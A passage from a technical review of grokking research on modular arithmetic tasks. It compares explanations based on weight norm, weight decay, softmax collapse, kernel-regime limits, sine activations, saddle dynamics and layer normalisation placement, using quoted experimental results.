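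The norm ratio is a weaker predictor. As the modulus rose from 53 to 127, the predicted delay fell from 1,679 steps to 1,004, while the measured delay fell from 2,086 to 585. The formula correctly predicted a decrease but understated its size. On multiplication modulo 97, the delay was 3,320 steps, 3.5 times as long as for addition. Truong and colleagues say the larger norm ratio, about 24, predicts this, but its logarithm was only 21% higher than for addition.

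They also prove that a delay can occur only if the norm is higher at memorisation than after generalisation. The proof covers delays that arise from shrinking norms, so it does not rule out other causes. Power and colleagues' million-step run generalised without weight decay, which suggests that other causes exist.

### Holding the weight norm fixed

In all of these runs, other things were changing while the norm fell. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, isolated the norm's effect. They first trained networks normally and recorded the norm at which each one generalised. In new runs, they let each network memorise and then rescaled all its weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen multiple of that value.

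The main network was an MLP with one hidden layer, trained with AdamW on 40% of the pairs for addition modulo 59. In ordinary training, it generalised at a norm of about 54.6. The team repeated the experiment with a one-layer attention model without layer normalisation. Each entry in the table is the median number of steps to 90% held-out accuracy over 16 seeds.

| Norm held at | MLP | Attention model |
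|---|---|---|
| 0.85 × usual value | 1,492 | 718 |
| 1.00 × usual value | 4,077 | 6,608 |
| 1.15 × usual value | 13,426 | 73,966 |

Every network in the table generalised, whatever its norm. There was no threshold that the norm had to cross first, contrary to what both Liu and colleagues' account and the delay law assume. Raising the norm increased the time to generalise exponentially over this range. For the MLP, raising it by 10% of its usual value roughly doubled the time.

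The norm mattered more than the learning rate here. Raising the learning rate eightfold at the usual norm cut the time from 4,077 steps to 1,256, a smaller change than the ninefold difference between the first and last rows. The norm had to stay high to have much effect. When the team rescaled the weights once and then let training continue, the timing differed from normal by no more than about 15%.

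These experiments are the best evidence that the weight norm helps to cause the delay, but they also show an effect of architecture. The attention model was about twice as sensitive to the norm as the other network, as measured by the exponent in its delay formula. Increasing the norm by 10% of its usual value made the attention model take almost five times as long. It was faster than the other network at the lowest norm but much slower at the highest.

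With layer normalisation, the link between the overall weight norm and the delay largely disappeared. Layer normalisation rescales its input, so the size of the weights before it has little effect on the output. Fixing the norm of any one group of weights changed the timing by about a factor of two at most. The overall weight norm's control over the delay therefore depends on a single architectural component.

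Truong and colleagues also cite evidence against a general role for the norm. Golechha reported grokking on images and film reviews without weight decay, while the norm was rising. Minegishi and colleagues found that a network with most of its connections removed generalised faster than a full network with the same norm. Truong and colleagues accept a role for the norm only where it sets the scale of the network's output.

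### Runaway logits

Large weights also produce large logits, which can cause a different problem. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the right answer. Once the network gets every training example right, doubling all its logits moves the probabilities of the right answers closer to 1, which lowers the loss further. Without weight decay, training can therefore keep enlarging the logits without changing any answers.

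Prieto and colleagues (2025) traced some failures to grok to this growth. Softmax, the step that turns logits into probabilities, raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total. Computers usually do this with about seven significant digits. Suppose there are 113 possible answers and the right one has a logit 22 higher than each of the others. If the right answer contributes 1 to the total, the other 112 together contribute 112 × e^(−22), or about 0.00000003. That is too little to change a stored value of 1, so the computed probability of the right answer is exactly 1. The loss is then exactly 0, and so is the part of the gradient that would raise the right answer's logit.

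Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (Ootani, 2026) summarises their findings as showing that softmax collapse prevents grokking in networks trained without regularisation, and that a more numerically stable activation fixes the problem. On this account, a network can fail to generalise because of the loss function and arithmetic precision, even if its architecture can do the task. The account is less useful for explaining the delay in runs with weight decay, because weight decay limits the growth of the weights.

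### From lazy to rich training

In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023), Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues propose that the delay is the time a network takes to develop useful features. In their account, the network first fits its training data in the lazy regime, where its features barely change, and generalises when it later enters the rich regime.

Multiplying a network's output by a constant α controls how lazy the network is. When α is large, a small change in the weights has a large effect on the output, so the network can fit the training data while its features change little.

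Changing α can also change the size of each training step, which would separately affect the delay. Kumar and colleagues compensated by dividing the learning rate by α². Singh and colleagues show why this correction works for squared loss and plain gradient descent but fails in the usual transformer experiments.

Let f be the network's original output, θ its weights, and h = αf the scaled output. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss L is

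∂L/∂θ = α · (∂L/∂h) · (∂f/∂θ)

This already contains one factor of α. The rest depends on the loss and the optimiser:

1. With squared loss, L = ½(h − y)², where y is the target. Then ∂L/∂h = αf − y, which grows roughly in proportion to α when α is large. The full gradient therefore grows as α².
2. Plain gradient descent changes the weights by η times the gradient. Setting η = η₀/α², where η₀ is the original learning rate, cancels the growth and keeps the steps about the same size.
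3. With cross-entropy, the derivative for answer j is p_j − y_j, where p_j is the probability given to that answer and y_j is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others. This is always between −1 and 1, however large α is. The gradient now grows only about as fast as α.
4. AdamW changes the weights by about η · m/√v, where m is a running average of the gradient and v is a running average of its square. Multiplying the gradient by α multiplies both m and √v by α, so the remaining factor cancels.

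With cross-entropy and AdamW, the size of the steps therefore hardly depends on α, at least early in training, so dividing the learning rate by α² creates the difference in step size it was supposed to remove. If α = 10 and the original learning rate is 0.001, the new rate is 0.00001 and each step is 100 times smaller. Standard versions of AdamW also multiply weight decay by the learning rate, so the weights shrink 100 times more slowly. A network with these settings would take far longer to generalise whether or not it was lazy.

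Singh and colleagues tested this on a one-layer transformer learning addition modulo 113. With the correction, larger values of α delayed generalisation, as the lazy-to-rich account predicts. When they kept the learning rate at 0.001, larger values of α led to faster generalisation. They attribute this reversal to α now acting like the inverse of a softmax temperature, which controls how sharply the probabilities favour the highest logit.

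They also measured the features directly, using the vectors that the transformer passes to its readout for the training examples. The effective rank of these vectors, roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary, changed continuously throughout training. Singh and colleagues conclude that the network was learning features all along and that a switch from lazy to rich training is too simple a description.

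The reversal is a serious problem for experiments that use α to measure laziness in transformers trained this way. It does not affect results from squared loss and plain gradient descent, where the derivation supports the correction. The rank measurements are less decisive. They rule out features that stay frozen until the network generalises, but features could still change early in ways that do little for generalisation until later.

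### Comparing a transformer with an MLP

These explanations give reasons to expect settings to matter, but they do not establish how much architecture matters once the settings are right. Manir and Rupa tried to measure this on addition modulo 97, training every network on the same 1,882 pairs (20% of the table).

Their transformer had one layer, a width of 512 and four attention heads. They trained it using AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1. The MLP had four hidden layers, also 512 wide, with GELU activations. They trained it with a learning rate of 0.03 and a weight decay of 0.0005, using SGD with momentum, which adds a running average of past steps to each new one.

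All five runs of each network generalised. The mean delay was 45,600 steps for the MLP and 50,800 for the transformer, a ratio of 1.11. In an earlier version of the comparison the ratio was 2.18, and Manir and Rupa traced the difference to a poor choice of learning rate and weight decay for the transformer. They concluded that much of the apparent gap between architectures comes from training settings.

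They then searched for the best weight decay for each network and ran the comparison again with five seeds. The MLP's mean delay fell to 26,800 steps, but the transformer's stayed at 50,800, which raised the ratio to 1.90. Manir and Rupa call this their definitive comparison and say it shows architecture has a real, if moderate, effect. Their abstract nevertheless gives the ratio of 1.11.

Their explanation for the change is also puzzling. They attribute the small first gap to the transformer's suboptimal weight decay, but a poor setting for the slower network should make the gap larger. The gap actually grew because the MLP improved. In the search, a weight decay of 5 had seemed to help the transformer, with a mean delay of 24,000 steps over three seeds, but this advantage vanished in the five-seed comparison.

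Neither ratio is precise. In the first comparison, the transformer's delays ranged from 30,000 to 76,000 steps, and a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference in means runs from the transformer being about 22,000 steps faster to about 33,000 steps slower. The interval for the second comparison is wider and also includes zero. The results are compatible with no difference between the architectures, but also with the transformer taking more than twice as long.

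The word "matched" could also mislead, because Manir and Rupa trained each network with the optimiser and settings that suited it, rather than using the same ones for both. This is a fair way to test which network generalises sooner in good conditions, but it cannot isolate the effect of architecture, because the optimiser changes along with it.

There is a practical reason for using different settings. When Truong and colleagues trained their transformer with SGD, using the learning rate and weight decay that worked for AdamW, the weights shrank almost to zero and the network never memorised anything. An alternative is to train both networks with AdamW and tune the settings separately. This is feasible, since the MLP and the attention model in the fixed-norm experiments both grokked with AdamW.

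The architectures also differ in how much they can learn from each example. Manir and Rupa's MLP ignores the order of its inputs, so each example also gives it the answer for the same inputs swapped, and a random 20% of the table covers about 36% of it. The transformer has to learn that order does not matter. This should favour the MLP, particularly with so little data, and changing the learning rate would not remove the advantage.

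### How far weight decay explains the delays

Manir and Rupa's clearest support for the settings view comes from varying the MLP's weight decay while holding its architecture constant, with three seeds for each value.

| Weight decay | Runs that generalised | Mean delay in steps | Delay × weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0 of 3 | – | – |
| 0.00005 | 1 of 3 | 388,000 | 19 |
| 0.0001 | 3 of 3 | 220,000 | 22 |
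| 0.0005 | 3 of 3 | 45,333 | 23 |
| 0.001 | 3 of 3 | 25,333 | 25 |
| 0.002 | 0 of 3 | – | – |

The last column is almost constant, as expected if the delay is inversely proportional to weight decay. Within the range where all three runs succeeded, weight decay changed the delay almost ninefold, far more than the difference in delay between the MLP and the transformer. At a weight decay of 0.002, twice the best value, the network could not fit the training data.

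The transformer did not follow this pattern. Its mean delay was 202,667 steps at a weight decay of 0.1 and 35,333 at 0.5. It then rose to 44,000 at 1 and 65,333 at 2, before falling to 24,000 at 5. Some of this variation is probably chance, since each value had only three seeds, but increasing weight decay tenfold from 0.5 to 5 clearly did not cut the delay tenfold.

The same transformer is a hard test of the delay law, because it had the same modulus, learning rate and weight decay as Truong and colleagues' worked case. In a run where Manir and Rupa tracked the weights, the root-mean-square weight fell from 0.126 at the start to 0.0254 when the network generalised. The squared norm therefore fell by a factor of about 25, whose natural logarithm is 3.2. At a contraction rate of 0.002, the law predicts a delay of about 1,600 steps, but the actual delay was 58,000 steps.

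Starting from the norm at memorisation, as the law requires, could change the prediction somewhat, but accounting for 58,000 steps at that rate would require a ratio with more than 50 digits. The amount of data is a more likely reason, since Manir and Rupa trained on 20% of the pairs and Truong and colleagues on 50%. The law includes data only through its effect on the norms. Manir and Rupa's transformer was also wider and used layer normalisation, which weakens the link between weight norm and output.

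Manir and Rupa still see signs of a common threshold. In five networks of width 512, the root-mean-square weight at generalisation averaged 0.0219. A ReLU network and a GELU network had almost the same value, although the ReLU network took 180,000 steps to generalise and the GELU network took 26,000. Manir and Rupa infer that the activation function affects how quickly the weight norm falls, not the norm at which the network generalises.

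Each of these results comes from a single seed, and the GELU network in that comparison had twice the weight decay of the ReLU network. With equal weight decay, the GELU network took 54,000 steps, which reduced the difference from sevenfold to about 3.3-fold. The fixed-norm experiments also suggest that networks may generalise at similar norms because weight decay takes them there on a similar timescale, even though they could generalise at other norms too.

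### Depth and activation functions

Manir and Rupa also compared MLPs with two, four and eight hidden layers. With two layers, four of five runs generalised within 400,000 steps, with a mean delay of 72,000 steps. No runs with four layers did, but three of five with eight layers did, and their mean delay was 33,333 steps. They concluded that deeper networks need components that stabilise training.

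The eight-layer network did have such components, but it differed from the others in more than depth. It was 512 wide instead of 256, used layer normalisation and residual connections, and had a limit on the size of its gradients. Any of these could have helped, so the comparison cannot separate their effects from that of depth.

None of the four-layer runs reached 99% training accuracy, so they failed to memorise the data rather than failing to grok. In their later discussion of activation functions, Manir and Rupa attribute this to a weight decay too strong for a GELU network of that width. The MLP they compared with the transformer also had four hidden layers and no residual connections, but it was wider and trained with a higher learning rate and weaker weight decay. All five of its runs generalised.

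The ranking of activation functions changed between the same two groups of settings. Setting A had a width of 256, a learning rate of 0.01 and a weight decay of 0.002. Setting B had a width of 512, a learning rate of 0.03 and a weight decay of 0.0005. All networks had four hidden layers. The mean delays exclude runs that did not generalise.

| Activation function | Setting A: successes | Setting A: mean delay | Setting B: successes | Setting B: mean delay |
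|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | 0 of 5 | – | 5 of 5 | 45,600 |
| ReLU | 2 of 5 | 266,000 | 5 of 5 | 196,800 |
| Tanh | 3 of 5 | 242,667 | 2 of 5 | 188,000 |

GELU was the worst activation function for modular addition in setting A and the best in setting B, so testing only one setting would have led to a wrong general conclusion. The settings also differ in width, which is usually considered part of the architecture, so the reversal is not due to training settings alone.

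Setting B also contains some of the study's best evidence that architecture matters. The GELU and ReLU networks had the same optimiser, learning rate, weight decay, width and depth. Every run generalised, but the ReLU networks took 4.3 times as long on average. On modular multiplication, with a different weight decay, the difference was 3.8-fold. Manir and Rupa did not tune the settings separately for each activation function, so tuning might narrow the gap, as it did at first for the transformer and MLP. Singh and colleagues also changed the delay by moving layer normalisation, without changing the training settings.

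### Success rates and chance

Chance affects both how long the delay lasts and whether a network generalises at all. Ootani studied this using a two-layer transformer with 11,856 weights, small enough to train hundreds of times. One task was addition modulo 10, with 80 of the 100 possible pairs used for training. A run counted as a success if its held-out accuracy ever reached 70%.

The success rate depended heavily on weight decay. It was 20% with no weight decay, 27% at 0.01, 90% at 0.1 and zero at 1. The amount of training data also affected success. On a harder task, calculating ab + cd modulo 10, none of the ten runs trained on about 8% of the possible inputs succeeded, while all five trained on 40% did. The architecture stayed the same within each comparison. A claim that a network "can grok" a task is therefore incomplete without the training settings and the amount of data.

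Even the same seed and settings did not guarantee the same outcome. Ootani ran 300 seeds on one processor thread and again on four. The number of threads affects only the order in which the computer adds numbers, and hence how it rounds the results. Yet this changed 49 of the 300 outcomes from success to failure or the reverse. The total number of successes changed little, from 74 on one thread to 81 on four.

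Several of Ootani's early findings failed to replicate. For example, training on a graphics processor seemed to suppress grokking, with a success rate of 45% compared with 95% on an ordinary processor. In a controlled comparison over 100 seeds, the rates were 85% and 86%.

Ootani's network had some prior training on ordinary text and generalised soon after memorising, so the results concern success rates more than long delays. Success rates based on few seeds are imprecise, and this applies equally to larger networks. Ootani estimates that a rate based on ten seeds has a margin of error of 15 to 30 percentage points. Manir and Rupa's depth comparison used five seeds per network. By the same method, four successes in five are compatible with a true rate of 38% to 96%, three in five with 23% to 88%, and none in five with anything up to 43%.

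## The view that the order of solutions follows from how each architecture learns

Training settings can lengthen, shorten or remove the delay, but they do not explain why a network that groks memorises before it finds the rule. A third group of researchers looks for the reason in gradient descent. They think it reaches solutions in a particular order, and that the architecture determines which come early.

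Most of the support for this view is mathematical. A proof that a network can represent the rule does not show that training will find it. Even when a proof establishes the order in which a network finds solutions, it may not establish how long the delay is before it generalises.

### Why early training leads to memorising

Mohamadi and colleagues asked why so many architectures memorise modular addition first. They attribute this to the combination of two properties of early training, the kernel regime and permutation equivariance.

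The kernel regime is a precise version of lazy training. While the weights θ are still close to their starting values θ₀, the network's output is almost a linear function of how far they have moved:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

Here ∇f lists how strongly each weight affects the output for input x. Training on an example xᵢ moves the weights along ∇f(xᵢ; θ₀), which changes the output for any other input x in proportion to

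K(x, xᵢ) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(xᵢ; θ₀)

K is the kernel, a measure of the similarity between two inputs. The starting weights determine it before training begins. What the network learns about x is then a weighted sum of x's similarities to the n training examples:

λ₁K(x, x₁) + λ₂K(x, x₂) + … + λₙK(x, xₙ)

Training can adjust the coefficients λ but not the similarities.

Permutation equivariance means that a learner has no built-in preference among symbols. If an experimenter swaps the names 5 and 90 wherever they appear as the first number, an equivariant learner ends up with the same predictions, except with those two names swapped. Gradient descent and Adam both have this property if the network receives each number as a separate symbol and its starting weights are drawn independently from one distribution.

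In the kernel regime, this symmetry means that the kernel of a very wide network can depend only on which numbers two inputs share, because random differences between symbols average out. Mohamadi and colleagues calculated part of the kernel, the average contribution of the readout weights, for their two-layer network with squared hidden units. For a given candidate answer and uniformly distributed starting weights, this part is proportional to 4 for two pairs with no matching number, 4.8 for pairs with one match, and 9.6 for identical pairs.

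By this measure, (5, 4) is as similar to (5, 3) as it is to (5, 80). The most similar training examples are also misleading, because 5 + b has the same answer as 5 + 4 only when b is 4.

The theorem itself covers every permutation-equivariant kernel method, whatever the architecture behind it. The target for each pair is a 1 at the right answer and 0 at the others. L is the squared loss over the whole table, averaged over random training sets, and L₀ is the loss of a network that always outputs zeros. With n training pairs,

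L / L₀ ≥ 1 − 1/p − (n/p²) · e^(2/(p − 1))

For p = 113 and training on 30% of the pairs, the right-hand side is 0.69. A lookup table that stores the training pairs and outputs zeros for all others would have a loss of 0.70. A network in the kernel regime can therefore do hardly any better than a lookup table, and it needs at least 48% of all pairs to halve the loss.

The proof has three main steps:

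1. Rename the first numbers, the second numbers and the answers at random. Because the learner is equivariant, its average loss on ordinary addition equals its average loss over all these renamed tables.
2. The training inputs and the kernel fix the set of functions that the learner can combine. The training answers affect only the coefficients.
3. The renamed tables are so different from each other that a small set of functions cannot approximate most of them. Each extra training pair can lower the average loss by only about 1/p² of L₀.

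The theorem limits squared loss but not accuracy. A network that output 0.01 for every right answer and 0 for every wrong one would have perfect accuracy but 98% of the loss L₀. Mohamadi and colleagues expect a similar limit for accuracy but do not prove one.

They also prove that a network with a wide enough hidden layer can fit its training data in the kernel regime. The proof covers a version of the task in which the network judges whether a proposed answer c is correct. Together, the two results predict that a network memorises before it learns the rule, but they do not predict the delay between the two, because they do not determine how long the network stays in the kernel regime.

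Architecture also matters less here than one might expect, because the same limit applies to any network with this symmetry. This helps to explain why such different networks all memorise first. An architecture could escape the limit only if it had some built-in relation between the numbers, such as a fixed encoding that places them around a circle.

### What changes when the network learns features

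Once the features change, training can alter the similarities as well as the coefficients, and the lower bound no longer applies. For this stage, Mohamadi and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error rate. It applies to their two-layer network if the hidden layer has at least 8p units, but no more than a constant multiple of p, and if the network fits every training pair with a large margin. The margin is the gap between the right answer's logit and the highest wrong one, measured relative to the largest weight. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the error rate over all pairs is then at most

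√(p^(5/3) / n)

The number of training pairs required therefore grows as p^(5/3), more slowly than the p² pairs in the full table. By this formula, the share of the table needed falls from about 21% at p = 113 to 10% at p = 1,009. These percentages show only the trend, because the formula leaves out constant factors. Mohamadi and colleagues trained on 2p^(5/3) pairs in their experiments, which would be 41% of the table at p = 113. The advantage over the kernel regime is clear for large p but modest at the sizes that most grokking experiments use.

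The proof adds a little random noise to every weight. If the margins are large and the weights small, the noise does not change any of the training answers. The weights then need only rough values, which limits how many arbitrary answers they can store. A network that fits a large training set in this way is likely to have found a regularity.

Mohamadi and colleagues constructed a suitable network by hand, using Fourier features. The theorem establishes that this kind of solution generalises, but they did not prove that gradient descent finds one, or when it would. Their evidence that it does comes from experiments in which networks trained with a tiny penalty on the largest weight generalised, and their largest weight did not grow with p.

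The team also measured how the kernel changed during training. In both their two-layer network and a one-layer transformer, it barely changed until the model had fitted its training pairs, and then changed drastically. Smaller starting weights closed the gap between training and test accuracy in the two-layer network, but also made training slower.

These measurements seem to conflict with those of Singh and colleagues, who found that a transformer's features changed continuously from the start. But the two groups measured different things, and Mohamadi and colleagues trained their transformer with plain gradient descent, while Singh and colleagues used AdamW. A sharp switch between regimes may be less typical with AdamW, which most of the grokking literature uses.

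### What sine units make possible

The squared units in that network are not periodic, so the network has to construct Fourier features from its weights. Huang and Li (2025), in *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition*, studied networks with a periodic activation function. The networks learn to add m numbers modulo p, and the main one is a two-layer MLP whose input is a count of how often each number appears.

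With sine units, a hidden layer of width two is enough for any modulus. For two numbers, with w = 360°/p, the construction is:

1. The first hidden unit adds the angles wa and wb and takes the sine, giving sin(w(a + b)).
2. The second does the same but adds 45° for each number. The two numbers together contribute 90°, which turns the sine into cos(w(a + b)).
3. The readout multiplies these values by sin(wc) and cos(wc) and adds the results, so the score for candidate c is cos(w(a + b − c)).

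This is the Fourier solution with a single frequency. Two units can therefore represent the rule exactly, but at p = 113 the right answer scores only slightly higher than its neighbours.

For ReLU networks without biases (constants added to each hidden unit's input), Huang and Li prove that the width d must satisfy

d ≥ (m − p) / (p + 2)

If m zeros are changed to ones one at a time, the right answer goes up by one at each step and returns to zero every p steps. Along this path, each candidate answer's score is made of straight segments, and each hidden unit adds at most one bend. With too few bends, the highest-scoring answer cannot change as often as the right answer does.

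The required width grows with the number of summands, not with the modulus. Adding 1,000 numbers modulo 97 takes at least ten ReLU units. For the standard task of adding two numbers, the lower bound is negative, so it does not rule out any width and cannot explain why ReLU networks grok on that task.

ReLU networks without biases have another limitation when the number of summands varies. The input for 1 + 1 + 1 is 1.5 times the input for 1 + 1, so every output is also 1.5 times as large. The same answer therefore has the highest output for both sums, even though the correct answers are 3 and 2. A sine network with biases can handle any number of summands with only two units.

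Huang and Li also find that a two-layer network of width d that fits its training set needs roughly d × p examples to generalise, whether it uses sine or ReLU. The benefit of sine is that d can be as small as two. They also prove that any learner that treats all answer labels alike needs a number of examples at least proportional to p, because training gives it no information about the label of an answer that never appears.

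These results are easiest to compare with those of Mohamadi and colleagues when the task is adding two numbers. The last column leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, so it shows relative scale, not actual requirements.

| Learner | Type of result | Examples grow as | Value at p = 113 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel regime, for low squared loss | Necessary | p² | 12,769 |
| Squared units, large margin | Sufficient | p^(5/3) | 2,641 |
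| Sine units, constant width | Sufficient | p | 113 |
| Any learner with no preference among answer labels | Necessary | p | 113 |

None of these results predicts how long training takes, and Huang and Li's experiments mostly report final accuracy, averaged over three seeds, rather than training time. Sine networks had higher test accuracy than ReLU networks with the same width and amount of data. In a one-layer transformer that added three numbers modulo 97, sine units needed fewer examples than ReLU or GELU. MLPs with sine units, trained on sums of 2 to 19 numbers, were still almost perfect on sums of several hundred numbers, while ReLU networks fell to chance.

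When Huang and Li replaced AdamW with plain SGD, sine networks improved much more slowly after fitting the training data and never reached the test accuracy they had with AdamW. A network can therefore be slow to find a solution that it can easily represent. The construction alone does not explain why Teney and colleagues' wave-shaped activation functions made learning ten times faster.

### Learning one unit at a time

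In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) explain why training often alternates between long plateaus and sudden improvements, and why each improvement tends to make the network's solution more complex.

This explanation depends on saddles. A saddle is a setting of the weights where the gradient is zero but the loss is not at a minimum, like the top of a mountain pass, where the ground is level but falls away on two sides. Near a saddle the gradient is very small, so each training step changes the weights only a little. The weights move away slowly at first, then faster, and the loss eventually drops.

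Saddles often correspond to the best solutions of smaller networks. Adding a second unit with all-zero weights to the best possible network with one hidden unit leaves the output unchanged and the gradient at zero, so training would stop there. But some nonzero weights for the second unit would usually lower the loss, which makes the point a saddle.

A wide network can also behave like a narrow one for a long time. If two units have identical weights, they receive identical gradients and remain identical. A unit whose weights are all zero stays at zero. A network close to either state effectively has fewer units than its width. Zhang and colleagues describe a pattern in which training leaves a saddle with h effective units, approaches the best solution with h + 1, and pauses again.

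The architecture determines what counts as a unit, and hence which solution comes next:

| Architecture | Unit | The next simplest solution has |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, linear | Independent direction in the weights | One more direction (higher rank) |
| Fully connected, ReLU | Hidden neuron | One more bend in its output |
| Convolutional | Kernel, a small filter applied across the whole input | One more filter |
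| Attention | Attention head | One more head |

In this view, a solution is simple if the given architecture can express it with few units. The same function could therefore be simple for one architecture and complex for another, so two networks could learn the parts of a task in different orders. Work on the prior over functions defines simplicity differently, by how briefly one can describe a network's outputs.

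Zhang and colleagues identify two reasons why units or directions join one after another. In linear networks, the cause is the data. Small weights grow exponentially, and they grow faster in directions more strongly related to the target. Suppose two directions start at 0.0001 and grow at rates of 1 and 0.5. When the stronger one reaches 1, the weaker one is only at 0.01, so the network has in effect learned the first direction before starting on the second.

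In linear self-attention, a simplified form of attention without the softmax, the cause is the starting weights. Each head's output depends on a product of two sets of its own weights, so larger heads grow disproportionately fast. The simplest equation with this behaviour is

dv/dt = v², with solution v(t) = 1 / (1/v(0) − t)

If two heads start at 0.010 and 0.008, the first reaches 1 at time 99, when the second is still at about 0.04. If the second starts at 0.0099 instead, it reaches 0.5 by then.

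The equation may also explain why extra heads can speed up learning. With more heads, the largest starting values tend to be closer together, so the next head is less far behind. In simulations, adding heads shortened the plateaus, while widening a linear fully connected network made little difference. Making all the directions in the data equally strong removed every plateau except the first in the linear network, but only shortened the plateaus in the attention model.

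The theory therefore predicts an order and indicates what makes each pause longer or shorter, but it does not give the number of steps in a practical training run. The analysis of training dynamics applies to two-layer networks with squared loss, very small learning steps and, usually, small starting weights. Some activation functions break the pattern. Tanh networks, for example, first learn a single direction but do not necessarily then reach the best one-unit solution.

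For deeper networks, Zhang and colleagues offer simulations and a conjecture. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026), in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, prove a partial result about how training leaves the first saddle, where all the weights are zero. Along the best escape route, one direction dominates the weights of the deeper layers. In layer ℓ, it is at least ℓ^(1/4) times as strong as any other, so in layer 16 it is at least twice as strong.

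Related work predicts how training time scales with the number of inputs. *SGD Learning on Neural Networks* (Abbe, Boix Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2023) defines the "leap" of a target function, roughly the largest number of new inputs that a network must combine at once to make progress. It conjectures that a fully connected network with d inputs takes about d^max(leap, 2) time to train, and proves a version of this for certain functions and two-layer networks. Parity on three bits has a leap of 3, because no single bit or pair of bits gives any information about the answer. If the conjecture holds, doubling the number of inputs would multiply the training time for this parity function by eight, compared with four for a function that the network can learn one input at a time.

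Saddles do not readily explain grokking, though. In grokking, held-out accuracy lags after the network has fitted its training data, but on a saddle-to-saddle plateau the network has not yet fitted them. Saddle-to-saddle learning also usually requires small starting weights, which made the grokking delay disappear in Mohamadi and colleagues' experiments. The two theories mostly describe opposite ends of the range of starting weight sizes. Larger weights let the network memorise in the kernel regime, while smaller ones force it to learn features before it can fit the data.

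### Slow and fast paths through training

In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied the order of events in real training runs instead of deriving it. For each task, they trained 40 copies of a network with different seeds and recorded 14 statistics of the weights at regular intervals, including the average size of the weights and how widely they varied.

They then fitted a hidden Markov model, a statistical model that assigns each moment in a sequence to one of a few unobserved states. This gave them a map of the states that training passes through and the transitions between them. They called a state a "detour" if some successful runs skip it and the runs that visit it tend to learn more slowly.

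In the modular addition experiments, which used Nanda and colleagues' one-layer transformer, some runs generalised thousands of epochs before others. The fastest went directly from the memorising state to the generalising state, while slower runs took one or two detours. On the direct path, the weight norm fell by 1.68 standard deviations between the two states. Runs that took a detour began with either a smaller fall (0.59) or a larger one (2.08). This fits Liu and colleagues' idea that networks generalise within a band of moderate weight norm.

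An MLP trained on sparse parity, where only three of 40 input bits matter, also had a fast path and a slow one. The weight norm fell at the start of the fast path and rose at the start of the slow one. Hu and colleagues did not vary the architecture on this task, so these results provide no evidence about whether normalisation or residual connections remove the slow path.

The share of time a run spent in each state accounted for 98% of the variation in learning time on modular addition and 96% on sparse parity. These figures are less impressive than they sound, because a run that generalises late necessarily spends more time in the states before generalisation, which guarantees some of the relationship. The team point out that their method describes slow runs after the fact and does not predict how long a new run will take.

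The team tested the effect of architecture most directly on image classification. A standard 18-layer network followed the same path in all 40 runs. The team then removed its residual connections and its batch normalisation, which rescales internal values using averages over a batch of examples. Without them, the runs split between two paths near the start of training. Runs on the faster path took an average of 3,530 steps to reach the accuracy threshold, and those on the slower path took an average of 7,260. Because the team removed both components together, the experiment does not show which one had prevented the split.

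For modular addition, Hu and colleagues added layer normalisation, which Nanda and colleagues had left out. The transformer learned about 30 times faster, and all 40 runs followed the same path, without the earlier detours. This was early evidence that a standard architectural component could remove most of the delay in generalising. However, Hu and colleagues also reduced the batch size, and one of their figure captions mentions a lower learning rate, so the speed-up could have come from layer normalisation, the training settings, or the two together.

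## How the position of layer normalisation changes the delay

The three views differ on why a change of architecture shortens the delay. The new architecture may suit the task better, or it may only control the size of the weights and internal vectors, which the training settings could also do. Researchers also disagree about whether the network learns a different algorithm or learns the same one sooner. Modular addition has a single correct rule, so findings from it may not hold when several rules fit the training data equally well.

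Singh and colleagues' experiments with layer normalisation mainly concern the choice between fitting the task and controlling scale. Layer normalisation is useful for studying this choice because it removes a vector's length. For example, (1, 3) and (10, 30) both become (−1, 1). A vector of 128 numbers loses only its length and its mean, so the network can still represent almost everything it could before. The operation is also not specific to addition.

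### Where the normalisation goes

Singh and colleagues placed layer normalisation at different points in a one-layer transformer. Attention computes a query from the vector at the equals sign, and a key and a value from the vector at each position. The match between query and key determines how much weight a position gets, and the value is the information that position passes on. An experimenter can normalise the input to the query, key or value separately, or normalise the input to the MLP.

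The rest of the setup followed Nanda and colleagues: addition modulo 113, 30% of the pairs for training, and AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1. Training lasted 10,000 epochs. Singh and colleagues averaged results for the four main variants over five seeds and counted a network as having generalised once its held-out loss fell below 0.01.

| Layer normalisation on | When the network generalised |
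|---|---|
| MLP input | First of the four main variants |
| MLP input and all attention inputs | Second |
| All attention inputs | Third, slightly before the network without normalisation |
| Nothing | Last of the four |
| Values only | Much earlier than without normalisation, but later than with MLP input alone |
| Queries and keys only | Not within 10,000 epochs |

How fast a variant memorised the training pairs did not predict how soon it generalised. The ranking was similar in three-layer transformers and with RMSNorm, which rescales a vector without subtracting its mean. The rescaling therefore seems to matter more than the centring.

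The last two rows show that normalising the values helps, while normalising the queries and keys hurts. Normalising all the attention inputs combines these changes, which may be why it made so little difference overall. The harm from normalising queries and keys would also explain why normalising the MLP input alone worked better than normalising everything. However, Singh and colleagues present averaged loss curves instead of a delay for each run. With five seeds, the small gap between normalising the attention inputs and normalising nothing could be chance.

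The benefit of layer normalisation has some independent support. Howe (2026), in *What Makes a Representational Prior Work?*, trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 97 with the same learning rate and weight decay. Adding layer normalisation before the network's components cut the median time to generalise from about 20,000 epochs to 6,250. An earlier study, *To grok or not to grok* (2023), trained networks on modular tasks with some deliberately wrong answers. Normalisation layers made the networks more likely to learn the rule and override the wrong answers. Batch normalisation had the strongest effect, apparently because its learned scales turned down the neurons that memorised, but this explanation did not work for layer normalisation.

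### Scale as a shortcut for memorising

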